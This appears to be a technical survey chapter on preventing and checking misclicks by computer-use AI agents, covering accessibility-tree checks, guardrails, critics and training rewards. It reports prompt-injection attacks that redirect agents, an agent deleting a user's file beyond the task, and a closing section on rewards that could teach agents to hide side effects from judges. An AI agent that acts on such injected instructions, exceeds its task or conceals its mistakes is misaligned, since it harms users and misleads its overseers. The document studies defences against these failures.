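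Zooming in too far can crop out information that identifies the target. A spreadsheet cell, for example, looks like any other once its row and column headings are gone. Wang and colleagues' AdaGround therefore uses two zooms, one with a fixed crop and one that adjusts to the apparent size of the target. With Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the fixed crop led to the right answer on 63.5% of items and the adjustable one on 59.6%, but at least one was right on 68.9%.

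When the two disagree, the system draws a red circle at each proposed position and asks the same model whether the circle is on the target. It keeps the position with the higher probability of "yes". In 227 of these disagreements, exactly one position was right, and the model chose it 177 times. If the model doesn't clearly confirm the chosen position, the system crosses it out on the screenshot and asks for another.

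| Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro | Accuracy | Calls to the model | Seconds per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zoom | 51.3% | 1 | 4.7 |
| One fixed crop | 63.5% | 2 | 7.3 |
| AdaGround | 66.2% | 12.5 | 24.9 |

Most of the gain comes from one extra call. The remaining 2.7 percentage points take more than ten further calls and about 18 seconds. The screen may change in that time, and zooming in can't reveal the change because all the crops come from the original screenshot. With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 75.9%, and the fixed crop alone provided all but two points of that gain. On ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are large, neither model gained significantly. A sensible harness would zoom once on small targets and use the full procedure only for clicks that could do harm.

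Some released products already offer zooming, and a model that can run code can also crop a screenshot itself. Anthropic's computer use tool has an optional zoom action, which shows the model a rectangle of its choice at full resolution. This helps the model identify a control or read an amount, but it must still place its click using the coordinates of the ordinary, smaller screenshot unless the harness converts them from the zoomed image.

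AdaGround can also decline to click when the target isn't on the screen. It declines if the model answers no both when asked whether anything on the screen matches the instruction and when asked whether the proposed position is right. On OSWorld-G, the 8B model made 15 correct refusals and 4 false ones under this rule. Using only the first question gave 24 correct refusals and 31 false ones. Some false refusals still prevent a wrong click, because the target was on the screen but the model would have missed it. With those included, the one-question rule would interrupt the user 36 more times and prevent about 19 more wrong clicks. If each interruption costs $1, that is worthwhile when an average wrong click costs more than about $1.90.

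### Confident errors, unfamiliar screens and tired users

A confidence threshold cannot filter out errors that the model makes with full confidence. For UI-TARS-7B-SFT, one of the models in the PACE experiments, only 46% of clicks were correct even among the 5% it was most confident about. Averaging confidence over a model's whole response can also hide uncertainty about the coordinates. MAI-UI-8B's confidence averaged 0.939 on ScreenSpot-Pro, although it hit only 49.4% of targets. The average was high because the response contains many easy words and symbols besides the coordinates.

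Asking the model to check its own click has a similar problem. When AdaGround compared a position with its zoomed-in replacement, the model gave both a probability of at least 0.999 in 45% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. A model that selects a plausible but wrong button may select it again when it checks.

Click confidence also covers only some kinds of error. An agent that mistakenly decides to pay Harlow Paint instead of Harlow Print may click exactly on the Harlow Paint row with 99% confidence. Its confidence would be equally high if the right button had moved since the screenshot.

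A threshold can also stop working when the data or the model changes. A developer might calibrate on professional desktop programs and then release the agent to people who use webmail, or the model's maker might update it. In either case, SafeGround's guarantee would no longer apply, and the method would not detect the change. ARGUS found a mild version of this problem even within one benchmark. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, discs meant to contain the target's centre 95% of the time did so 92.6% of the time, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between calibration and test items. The remedy is to keep recalibrating on clicks from actual use, which requires people to keep labelling them.

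The last weak point is the user. If an agent asks whenever it is 98% confident, 49 of every 50 questions will be about correct clicks. As users get into the habit of saying yes, *c* falls and each question becomes less useful. A harness can limit this by first zooming in or consulting a second model, and by saving questions for the clicks with the largest expected loss.

For expensive actions, the confidence value hardly affects the decision. The $200 order requires 99.5% confidence, and on ScreenSpot-Pro even the most confident 5% of EvoCUA-8B's clicks were right only 97.7% of the time. Until a developer can show better calibration on the screens its users see, its agent should ask before every such order. A confidence value is more useful for the many clicks with moderate stakes, where always asking would exhaust the user but never asking would let too many errors through.

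## Checking the click target against the accessibility tree and the DOM

A confidence value comes from the same model that chose the click, so it can be high when the model is wrong. The browser or operating system has its own record of which element is at each point on the screen. A harness can check this record just before a click and stop the click if the wrong element is at that point.

### The element under the point

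The check has five steps:

1. The agent states its target as a name and a role, such as "Save, button", and gives the point it wants to click.
2. The harness converts the point to the exact position where the mouse event will happen.
3. It asks the browser or operating system which element is there.
4. If the answer is only part of a control, such as the icon inside a button, the harness moves up the tree to the control itself.
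5. It compares the role and name with the agent's statement. If they match, the click goes through. If they don't, the harness stops the click and gives the agent a new screenshot.

The call in step 3 depends on the platform:

| Platform | Call |
|---|---|
| Web page, from a script in the page | `document.elementFromPoint(x, y)` |
| Chrome, from outside the page | `DOM.getNodeForLocation`, then `Accessibility.getPartialAXTree` |
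| Windows | `IUIAutomation::ElementFromPoint` |
| macOS | `AXUIElementCopyElementAtPosition` |
| Linux | `atspi_component_get_accessible_at_point` |

Each call has quirks. According to MDN's *Document* page on the browser call, coordinates start at the corner of the visible page area, not the screen. If that area begins 140 pixels down the screen and the page isn't zoomed, the harness must look up the Pay button at (1680, 1084) instead of (1680, 1224). If the point is inside a frame holding another document, the call returns the frame, and the harness has to repeat the query inside it. On Linux, the call returns a direct child of the element it starts from, so the harness may need to repeat it down the tree. On Windows, Microsoft warns that the call returns an error if the element is already gone, and suggests retrying.

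Step 4 is often needed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, used a similar lookup to identify the elements people tapped in about 26,000 recorded actions on Android phones. In 44% of them, the element at the point wasn't clickable, so the researchers assigned the tap to the nearest clickable parent. In another 18%, none of the parents was clickable either. A harness that compared only the innermost element would raise many false alarms.

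### Three clicks on the invoice page

Here is how the check would handle three clicks from the invoice example:

| | The agent's stated target | Element at the point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | "Pay", button | "Pay", button | The click goes through |
| Near miss | "Paid in full", checkbox | Blank part of the form, no name | The harness stops the click |
| Dangerous mismatch | "Pay", button | "Pay all", button | The harness stops the click |

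In the near miss, the agent aims at the 16-pixel checkbox but is 10 pixels off. The click would have done nothing, so stopping it mainly keeps the agent from continuing as if it had ticked the box. A click on the words "Paid in full" beside the checkbox would probably have ticked it, so the harness should find the field a label belongs to before it compares names.

A dangerous mismatch occurs when a notice pushes "Pay all" under the pointer. The check catches this even if the screen looks the same, provided the lookup comes after the change. It would also catch a scaling offset, where the harness fails to convert the model's coordinates, as long as the lookup uses the same position as the mouse event.

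The comparison has to be strict. A rule that accepts any name containing the stated one would match "Save" with "Save (Ctrl+S)", but it would also match "Pay" with "Pay all" and let the agent pay every supplier. An exact comparison avoids this but stops some correct clicks, since the name in the tree can differ from the text on the screen. A sensible compromise is to ignore differences in capital letters, spaces and keyboard shortcuts, and treat any other extra word as a mismatch.

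Identical names are harder to handle. If every row in the invoice table has a "View" button, an agent that clicks one row too low will still get a match. The harness can prevent this by also comparing the row's text, but only if the agent states which row it wants.

### Why a model shouldn't check its own click

A harness could instead ask the model to check its own click. Liu and colleagues call this kind of self-check circular, because it relies on the same perception that produced the error.

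The lookup avoids this problem because the element's name comes from the application. But the target's name still comes from the model, so the check is only half independent. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Harlow Print. If the agent misreads the Harlow Paint row as Harlow Print, it states "Harlow Print" and the names don't match. If it confuses the two suppliers while planning, it states "Harlow Paint" and clicks the Harlow Paint row, so the check passes. To catch the second error, the harness would also have to compare the row with the user's request.

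An agent that selects elements by reference, such as `e12`, doesn't need the lookup to find out what it selected, but another element can still intercept its click. Playwright checks that the chosen element, and not something covering it, will receive the click. It also waits until the element has stayed in the same place for two animation frames.

### Agents with screenshots, structure or both

Developers can also give the tree to the agent to help it choose better targets. In the data-science tests by Rahman and colleagues, adding the tree to screenshots raised the success rate of eight out of nine models, and the average change across all nine was 3.7 percentage points. For the two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, most of the gain came from tasks in Jupyter, a notebook for running code in a browser. GPT-5's success rate rose from 17% to 40% on those tasks, but only from 25% to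 27% on tasks in VS Code, a programming editor. However, there were only about 52 Jupyter tasks, and GPT-4o did worse on them with the tree.

Those tests had no condition with the tree alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, included one when they tested GPT-5.4 on OSWorld. The agent could write and run code in every condition:

| Available besides code | Score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
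|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and tree | 65.6% | 28.6 | $2.52 |
| Tree only | 66.1% | 32.2 | $2.45 |
| Screenshots only | 62.8% | 33.3 | $2.82 |

Removing screenshots did not clearly change the score, because the gap between the first two rows is within run-to-run variation. Removing the tree lowered the score and raised the cost. But GPT-5.4 used the tree for 80% of its desktop calls when it had both the tree and screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and the mouse for 94% of its calls, so its score would probably drop much more without them.

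An earlier and much smaller comparison also found little benefit from adding screenshots to the accessibility tree. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a benchmark of manipulated web pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 ordinary tasks on a calendar site with the tree alone, and 9 of 105 with both the tree and a screenshot. The paper reports that the difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

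The number of tokens that the accessibility tree or DOM adds depends on how much of it the model has to read. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 result in which text-based agents used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens per step, compared with 1,196 for an agent using screenshots. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that the accessibility tree could add thousands of tokens to each step, although it reduced the number of steps in some applications.

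In the GPT-5.4 tests, by contrast, the agent with both sources used 10% fewer input tokens than the one without the tree. Hybrid Computer Use removes wrappers and repeated content from the tree, and after an action it normally returns only what has changed. CUA Driver, a rival interface that also offers the tree, scored 62.3% with the same model and cost $5.65 per task. How a harness presents the tree may therefore matter as much as whether the agent has it.

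These experiments measured completed tasks, so they don't show how many misclicks the tree prevented. Their overhead also doesn't apply to the element-under-the-point check, which adds almost nothing to the model's input because the harness does the comparison.

### Missing and misleading labels

The check works only if the element has a useful name. A button with visible text normally gets its name from that text. An icon usually needs a description from the developer, and many developers don't write one.

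Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how often these descriptions exist in AndroidControl, a collection of phone tasks from 2024. Elements that need a description under the researchers' rules occur almost 1.5 million times in it, and 57.3% of those occurrences had one. The share was 72% for buttons and 58% for images, but only 27% for input controls, such as text fields and switches. Counting the hint text inside empty fields raised the share for input controls to 31%. In Rico, a collection from 2017, the overall share was 17.7%, but the two collections cover different apps, so the difference doesn't measure how much developers have improved.

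The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, since some of the undescribed images are decoration and an element can also take its name from a separate label. The best figure for the check is that 70% of the icons and other tappable graphics people tapped while doing tasks had a description. On Android, the harness might therefore have nothing to compare for up to three in ten taps on icons. The study didn't cover websites or desktop programs.

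Some descriptions are useless placeholders, such as "button", a bare number or the element's internal identifier. These made up about 2% of the descriptions in AndroidControl and 10% of those in Rico. The researchers found them with a rule, which they note misses descriptions that are fluent but wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how common that more dangerous kind is. If a developer makes a Delete button by copying an Archive button and changing its icon to a bin, but forgets to change the description, an agent looking for Archive could click Delete and pass the check.

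### Canvases, hidden elements and failed lookups

When an application draws its interface on a single canvas, looking up the click target returns the whole canvas instead of the button the agent is about to click. In a remote desktop, the lookup may return only the window that displays the remote screen. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on several platforms, used only screenshots for its main tests because accessibility data can be incomplete or unavailable.

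Trees can also contain elements that nobody can see. In Rico, 48.7% of the recorded elements had no positive area, and 1,716 of those were still flagged as visible. An agent choosing from an unfiltered list could pick one of them. Looking up the element at a point mostly avoids this, since the browser call returns the topmost element there. Trees can also omit elements. An application may not add an item in a long list to the tree until the user scrolls to it, and a harness that shortens a very large tree to save tokens can cut out the target.

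An invisible layer on top of a button can cause a false alarm. In an example from Playwright, an application deliberately places another element over a control when the pointer reaches it. The control works normally, but the check can't distinguish this overlay from a fault that sends the click elsewhere.

Sometimes the lookup itself fails. On Windows, the application supplies the result, and Microsoft expects it to return the element that would receive mouse input. An application that doesn't do this can mislead the harness. GNOME's *a11y* bug report describes a Linux demonstration program in which the lookup returned nothing at a point where there was an element.

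A developer has to decide in advance what the harness should do when it finds no usable name for the click target. Stopping every such click would make the agent unusable in some applications, but allowing them all would remove the protection. The harness can't allow only the harmless clicks because it can't determine what an unnamed element does. It could instead apply a different rule depending on the application or website, such as allowing clicks on unnamed elements in a photo viewer but stopping them on a bank's website.

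### Merging pictures with accessibility data

An agent can also get missing names from the screenshot. *Tactile* (2026) describes a system that combines accessibility elements, lines of recognised text and visually detected regions into one ranked list of targets. A Send button ranks higher when it appears in the tree and the word "Send" is recognised in the same place than when only one of these is true. The system then chooses the safest way to act. It uses the application's own press command if there is one, clicks the centre of the text if there isn't, and falls back on visual control when it has no reliable structure.

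Screenshots can also be used to correct the accessibility tree. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project to build agents from data collected on several platforms, marks an element on the screenshot and asks a model whether the element is on the top layer and clickable. This can remove elements that are listed in the tree but covered by a dialog.

Hybrid Computer Use keeps the two sources separate and uses a different check for each. If the agent selected an element from the tree, the harness confirms just before acting that the same element still exists. If the element is gone or has been replaced, the harness rejects the action and doesn't substitute another element with a similar name. If the agent gave coordinates, the harness compares the arrangement of windows with the last screenshot. This second check compares only windows, so it would probably miss a notice that moves buttons within a page. Wang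 and colleagues removed whole channels in their experiments but not these checks, so the results don't show how many wrong actions the checks prevented.

### A guardrail for pictures and reasons

Liu and colleagues built a check that needs no accessibility data. It receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the agent's written reason for each click, and uses two channels:

- **Image.** The guardrail cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click and finds the most similar picture in a reference set of permitted and restricted controls.
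- **Text.** It compares the agent's reason with a set of safe and dangerous descriptions, such as "save the current document to disk" and "disable the system firewall protection".

It blocks the click if either channel finds a closer match on the restricted side. Both channels use a small model that runs separately from the agent and takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre processor.

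The researchers tested it on 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks on each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks (recall) and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones (specificity). The image channel alone blocked 83.1% with the same specificity, so adding the text channel blocked another 34 wrong clicks without blocking more correct ones.

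Three-quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, far more than in ordinary use. If only 20 clicks in 1,000 were wrong, and the guardrail's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would block about 17 of the wrong clicks, along with about 110 correct ones. If false alarms are independent, an agent making 20 correct clicks would have at least one of them blocked 91% of the time.

The simulated errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. They seem to have been clicks at random positions on the screen, whereas many real misclicks land close to the target. In the half-size invoice screenshot, "Pay all" is 40 pixels above "Pay", so a square centred on one button includes most of the other.

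Plain buttons are a more basic problem. In a test of 20 clicks on grey buttons such as Send and Confirm, the image channel blocked none of the ten dangerous clicks. The text channel, which checks the agent's written reason for clicking, blocked all ten and allowed the ten safe ones. The reasons included "Sending stolen API keys to external server", so this is good evidence that the text channel can catch a stated bad intention. It doesn't help with a misclick, because an agent that hits Send by accident will have written a harmless reason for clicking something else, and both channels could then approve the click.

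The guardrail never directly compares the button with the reason for clicking it. In another test, it blocked all seven harmful clicks, but the researchers count only one as a real mismatch between intention and target, in which the agent meant to click "Cancel" and hit "Install Now". It blocked the other six because the controls looked dangerous. It also blocked two of six safe clicks, one on "Send" and one to delete something the user had asked the agent to delete.

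Someone has to build the reference sets by hand for each workplace, and adding examples doesn't always help. When the researchers expanded the text set from 20 descriptions to 40 and compared each click with the average of each side, the share of safe clicks allowed fell from 50% to 17%. Matching each click to the closest example worked better. A text set built from a different collection of attacks blocked every safe instruction.

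### What each source catches

The element lookup and the image channel have different blind spots:

| Situation | Element under the point | Picture around the click |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay all" has moved under the pointer | Catches it | Misses it if both buttons are plain |
| A red Delete icon has no description | Has no name to compare | Can recognise it by its appearance |
| A Delete icon has the description "Archive" | Misses it | Can catch it if the reference set has a similar icon |
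| The button is part of a canvas or remote desktop | Returns only the canvas or window | Can still examine it |
| An invisible layer covers the button | Catches it | Misses it |
| The agent clicks the right Pay button with the wrong amount in the form | Misses it | Misses it |

This suggests running the lookup first and using the image check only when the lookup returns no useful name. If the lookup failed this way on a tenth of clicks, false alarms from the image check would fall from about 110 per 1,000 clicks to about 11. The real figure would probably be higher, because many unnamed elements are icons. The image check did worst in programs such as Blender and Premiere, where small toolbar icons look alike.

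## Training agents to check the result of each action

Looking up the element under the pointer can stop a wrong click, but it can't show what a permitted click did. The agent may press the right button and get an error message, or the page may ignore the click. Post-action verification means looking at the screen after an action to check that it had the expected effect. When the agent selects a supplier in the invoice example, it could work like this:

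1. The agent states the change it expects: "The form will show Harlow Print and £1,250.00."
2. It clicks the row.
3. The harness takes a new screenshot.
4. The agent compares the form with its statement.
5. If they match, the agent continues. If nothing has changed, it waits, looks again and then retries. If the form shows Harlow Paint, it undoes the selection or clicks the right row.

The agent's prediction has to be specific, because "the form will update" would also be true if Harlow Paint loaded. Writing the prediction before the click keeps the agent from changing its expectation to match whatever appears.

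An agent can safely retry selecting a row, but not clicking Pay. If the site is slow, the screen may look unchanged even though the payment has gone through, and a second click could pay the supplier twice. Before clicking again, the agent should look for other evidence that the payment went through, such as a new entry in the list of payments.

The simplest way to get an agent to check its work is to ask it to. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool description, adapted from Qwen3-VL, with advice to wait and take another screenshot if a program is slow to respond, such as when the agent clicks the Firefox icon and no window opens. This advice helps with slow programs, but it doesn't cover checking for a wrong result. A developer can write stricter instructions, train the agent to check, or have a separate model do the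 checking, which researchers call a critic.

### Getting back after a wrong action

An agent that notices an error also needs to be able to repair it. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), Bang, Park and colleagues tested whether agents can return to where they were before they went wrong. They collected successful runs, replayed the actions, and kept only the runs that succeeded every time. They then replayed each run to a midpoint, led the agent off course by one or five steps, gave it up to ten steps to get back, and replayed the rest of the original actions. A recovery counted only if the recovered screen matched the earlier one and the task then succeeded, because a hidden setting might have changed even if the screens matched.

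When the agents carried on with the task, they rarely returned to the earlier screen. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, returned in less than 1% of cases on average. When the researchers showed agents the earlier screen and told them to return to it, the recovery rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The test is strict, since an agent that corrects a wrong amount by typing over it, without going back, would probably fail.

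General models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained much more from the instruction than open models with extra training on computer-use tasks did. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to recover from mistakes. This is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways.

The researchers then tested whether recovery helps agents complete tasks in OSWorld. They compared each model with itself, so a better base model can't explain the differences:

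| Model | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Each condition had only two runs, and all four differences are within the normal variation between runs. A separate test with three runs showed a clearer gain for Qwen3.5-9B, from 39.4% to 44.3%, but that result came from the best of four versions of the method.

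An agent also needs to check the result when it tries to undo an error, because the attempt can go wrong. In one run, a terminal window covered the font menu after such an attempt, and the agent scrolled as if the menu were still open.

### Training data and rewards

Developers can train an agent on demonstrations in which someone makes an error, notices it and repairs it. Bang and colleagues propose collecting the wrong state, the state to return to, and the actions that lead from one to the other. Developers have to exclude the wrong action from what the agent imitates, or the agent will learn the error along with the correction.

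Natural errors can be rare and hard to label, so researchers also create synthetic ones by altering a correct action in a successful run. They then know which action is wrong and what the agent should have done instead. But synthetic errors may not resemble the ones agents make.

Reinforcement learning on final success doesn't require any labelled errors. The agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the actions in the better runs more likely. Xue and colleagues used this method for their office and scientific software agent, with an AI judge deciding whether each run succeeded. Every action in a run gets the same credit:

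credit = (reward for the run − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each action in a successful run gets a credit of +1 and each action in a failed run gets −1. If the agent opened the wrong file in a successful run and then closed it, both actions get +1. Over many runs, training will favour checking if the runs that include checks succeed more often. But this is an imprecise way to teach checking, because a useful check gets no more credit than any routine click in the same run.

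Scoring individual steps or sub-goals gives more precise feedback. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system that writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. The process score is

points earned ÷ points available

The process score is separate from the yes-or-no judgement of whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login wall gets the full process score, although it fails the task. If training rewarded only final success, it would discourage every correct action in that run.

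### A critic that looks before and after each action

Lee and colleagues' system, HiViG, uses a separate 8-billion-parameter critic. After each action, the critic compares the old and new screenshots, decides whether the action had an effect, and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved. The agent reads this summary before choosing its next action. The critic then examines the proposed action on a screenshot with a red X at the click point. If the critic rejects the action, it gives a reason, and the agent tries again.

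Lee and colleagues trained the critic to recognise 12 types of error:

| Error type | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Grounding | The click lands just beside the right target |
| Visual hallucination | The agent targets an element that isn't there |
| Observation neglect | It searches for something already on the screen |
| Miscalibrated movement | It scrolls the wrong way or not far enough |
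| Mismatch with intent | It describes one action but issues another |
| Misjudged completion | It stops too early or continues after finishing |
| Missing prerequisite | It types without first selecting the field |
| Semantic | It clicks "Sign Up" when it needs "Log In" |
| Constraint neglect | It picks an item by the wrong author |
| Malformed command | The harness can't parse the action |
| Inefficient path | It deletes text one character at a time |
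| Bad timing | It acts while the page is still loading |

Of the 52,000 training examples, 20,000 train the critic to update the summary and 32,000 train it to judge actions. Half of the 32,000 contain synthetic errors. A larger model creates each error by altering a correct action from a successful run to fit one of the 12 types. The same model also uses the marked screenshot to write the reasoning the critic should learn.

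In 30% of the examples, the researchers hid the agent's description of what it was trying to click, so that the critic had to look at the X. A critic that reads "click the Sales menu" may approve the action even if the coordinates are on the Catalog icon next to it, as an earlier critic did. When the researchers hid no descriptions, success on a set of phone tasks fell from 51.5% to 47.1%.

Some of the synthetic errors may not be errors. With the labels hidden, three of the researchers chose the action they thought was correct in each of 50 pairs. Their majority choice matched the original labels 72.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. An automatic filter removed some bad examples, but the researchers agreed with its decisions only 76.6% of the time.

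The critic's training data also omits what a synthetic error would actually have done, because the larger model receives a standard outcome instead. For a grounding error, that outcome is a click on inactive space that does nothing. Near misses in the synthetic data are therefore harmless, whereas in the invoice example a near miss could land on Pay all, the element nearest to Pay.

HiViG raised the success rate of two agents on all three sets of tasks:

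| Tasks | Qwen3-VL-32B alone | With HiViG | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With HiViG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 13.0% | 25.3% | 30.5% | 45.5% |
| Phone apps | 44.2% | 51.5% | 58.0% | 61.6% |
| Windows programs | 35.7% | 38.0% | 35.8% | 44.2% |

The agents were the same with and without HiViG, so this is good evidence that a critic can help. The gain on Windows with Qwen is the least certain. It averaged only 1.6 percentage points across three runs.

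Reviewing the last action helped more than checking the next one. On the website tasks, the summaries alone raised Gemini's success rate to 42.9%, while the check before each click raised it to 35.1%. Qwen's success rate was 23.4% with the summaries and 21.4% with the check. A summary can keep an agent from repeating a click that did nothing, which is a common cause of failed runs.

Training the critic made little difference to the summaries. When an untrained model of the same size wrote the summaries and a trained critic checked the clicks, Qwen completed 24.7% of the website tasks, one task fewer than with the full system. Training seems to matter more for checking clicks. Qwen completed 12.3% of the tasks with the same untrained model and a critique prompt from an earlier system, compared with 21.4% with HiViG's click check. The prompts also differed, so training may not account for the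 whole gap.

Lee and colleagues tested the critic on a benchmark of actions that people had labelled as right or wrong. It rejected only 1.9% of the correct actions, and 89.7% of the actions it rejected were wrong. But its overall accuracy of 59.3% implies that it rejected only about 18% of the wrong actions.

Nearly half of the actions in that benchmark were wrong, far more than in ordinary use. If 20 of 1,000 actions were wrong and the critic's rates stayed the same, it would catch about four of the wrong actions and reject about 19 correct ones.

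### Judging an action against the user's aim

A guardrail can also check whether a proposed action serves the user's request. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, count an action as aligned if it follows the user's instruction instead of someone else's, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and plausibly contributes to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be aligned.

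Their benchmark, MisActBench, contains 2,264 labelled steps from 558 runs. Three people labelled each step, and 1,000 steps came out as misaligned. The researchers' own guardrail, DeAction, found some kinds more easily than others:

| Category | Steps | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Following malicious instructions on the screen | 562 | 89.9% |
| Harmful unintended behaviour | 210 | 73.8% |
| Other behaviour irrelevant to the task | 228 | 67.7% |

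DeAction begins with a quick check that approves obviously suitable actions, such as opening the mail program to send an email. For any other action, a model looks for malicious instructions on the screen, explains what the action does, predicts the outcome and compares it with the user's aim. If the model rejects the action, the agent receives the reasons and can revise its action up to three times.

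With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judging model, DeAction detected 76.8% of misaligned steps, and 89.9% of the steps it flagged were misaligned. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 82.8%, compared with 66.9% for the better of two earlier methods. Its lead ranged from 9 to 16 points across four judging models. The conference abstract of *When Actions Go Off-Task* gives the lead as more than 12 points, while the paper itself gives it as more than 15.

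These scores are weak evidence about misclicks. Most of the misaligned steps come from attacks, and the researchers inserted deliberate actions into good runs to get enough harmful unintended behaviour. In one, the user asks for the subtitles from a video, and the agent extracts them and then deletes the original video to tidy up. An annotator also removed uninformative steps such as clicks on empty space. To catch a misclick, DeAction would need to match coordinates to the right element, but Ning and colleagues report that it sometimes matches them to the wrong one.

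DeAction had little consistent effect on success in ordinary OSWorld tasks. The success rate rose from 26.0% to 30.7% for OpenAI's computer-use model and from 39.0% to 39.6% for OpenCUA-72B, but fell from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took the scores without DeAction from a public leaderboard, so small differences may come from the setup. The benefit was much clearer on tasks with malicious instructions, where the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude fell from 60% to 6%.

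DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps in the ordinary tasks, and many of these flags were probably false alarms. The tests used a faster judging model, GPT-5.1 Instant, whose MisActBench scores imply that it flags about a quarter of aligned steps, so false alarms could account for every flag. The false alarms did limited damage because the agent usually got a revised action approved within two attempts.

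### Critics that make the same mistake

A critic that looks at the same screenshot as the agent can misread it in the same way. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to delete an alarm on a phone but only closes its detailed view. The critic mistakes this for a deletion and records a success in the summary. The agent then has a false written confirmation, which may be worse than no check.

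Using a critic from a different model family than the agent may help. HiViG's critic is a Qwen model trained on data from a larger Qwen model, and it raised Gemini's average success rate by 9.0 percentage points and Qwen's by 7.3. The larger gain for Gemini is consistent with Qwen models missing the same errors, but two agents are too few to tell.

Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three AI judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, because strong judges tend to be wrong about the same runs. On the study's hardest cases, judges had more trouble catching failures that depended on reading the screen than failures of planning.

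A better remedy is to get new evidence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a second agent that operates the computer to find out whether a task succeeded. In one case, the first agent claimed to have switched on Do Not Disturb. The second agent found no decisive evidence in the old screenshots, so it opened the interface, ran commands to read the system settings, and concluded that the task had failed.

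*VeriCUA* (2026) uses a similar probe, which collects a fresh screenshot for each criterion before a judge decides. If the probe finds nothing relevant, the judge has to rely on the last screenshots from the original run. When the agent declares the task finished, *StateAct* (2026) checks the program's state, not the agent's account of what it did. This check can run up to three times.

A probe that clicks can also misclick. The agent checking Do Not Disturb opened the wrong pop-up and had to close it with the Escape key. Reading a setting or a file directly avoids that risk, but this works only when the program makes the information available. A probe that checks a list of the user's requirements can also miss unrequested changes. For example, it could confirm that the right supplier got £1,250.00 but miss a payment to another supplier.

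### Delays, loops and actions that can't be undone

HiViG roughly doubles the time an agent takes. In tests on 20 website tasks, the average step took 17.4 seconds with both checks and 8.2 seconds without them, a difference of about three minutes over a 20-step task. DeAction took up 7.2 seconds of the average 28.1-second step.

Both of HiViG's checks also lengthen the time between observation and action. At the rate assumed earlier, one unexpected change every ten minutes, the nine extra seconds add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance that the screen changes unexpectedly before each action. A harness that compares the screen with the last screenshot should therefore do so after the critic finishes.

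False alarms add up over a task. HiViG's critic wrongly rejects 1.9% of correct actions, so an agent taking 20 correct actions will have at least one rejected about a third of the time, if the errors are independent. The agent then has to justify the same action again or find an alternative, which may be worse.

A false alarm after an action can do more damage than one before it. Suppose the agent ticks the "paid in full" box and the check fails to detect the tick. The agent clicks again and clears the box. A limit on retries eventually stops the clicking, but it may leave the box unticked.

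Checking the result of an action can't unsend an email or recall a payment, which Lee and colleagues give as a reason to check actions before they happen. Checking afterwards is still useful for the steps that lead up to a consequential action. An agent that checks the form after selecting the supplier, and again after entering the amount, can correct both before it clicks Pay. The final click is still a risk, so the agent also needs to check the button itself before clicking. After the click, the agent can only alert the user quickly if it finds a mistake, which may help if the bank can still stop the payment.

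### Does rewarding success teach agents to hide side effects?

Suppose an agent sends the right email but accidentally archives another message. If the training reward depends only on whether the email was sent, this run earns the same full credit as one without the accident. Training then gives the agent no reason to avoid the accident, put the message back or tell the user about it, although it doesn't directly teach the agent to archive messages either.

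If the judge reads the agent's report and lowers the score for any accident it admits, the agent has an incentive to hide accidents. An agent that says nothing would then score higher than one that reports archiving the message. AI judges seem susceptible to this. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning and actions from what judges saw, 22.7% of verdicts changed, whereas changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5% to 7%.

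Judges are also poor at grading successful runs. Sun and colleagues asked them to rate how well the actions in each run matched the user's intent, on a scale where accidental actions lower the rating. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 58.7%, but giving every run the same rating would score 50%. A reward based on such ratings would barely distinguish a clean run from one with an accident.

A developer can make side effects affect an agent's score by checking for them separately. Rosset and colleagues built a system that checks each run separately for unrequested actions with material consequences, such as adding an extra item to a cart. Such an action almost always makes the run fail on outcome, and more serious actions lower the process score more. Xue and colleagues used a judge that compares the computer's state before and after the task, which could also reveal an accident. But they use the comparison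 to decide whether the agent met the task's requirements, so an unrelated change might not affect the reward.

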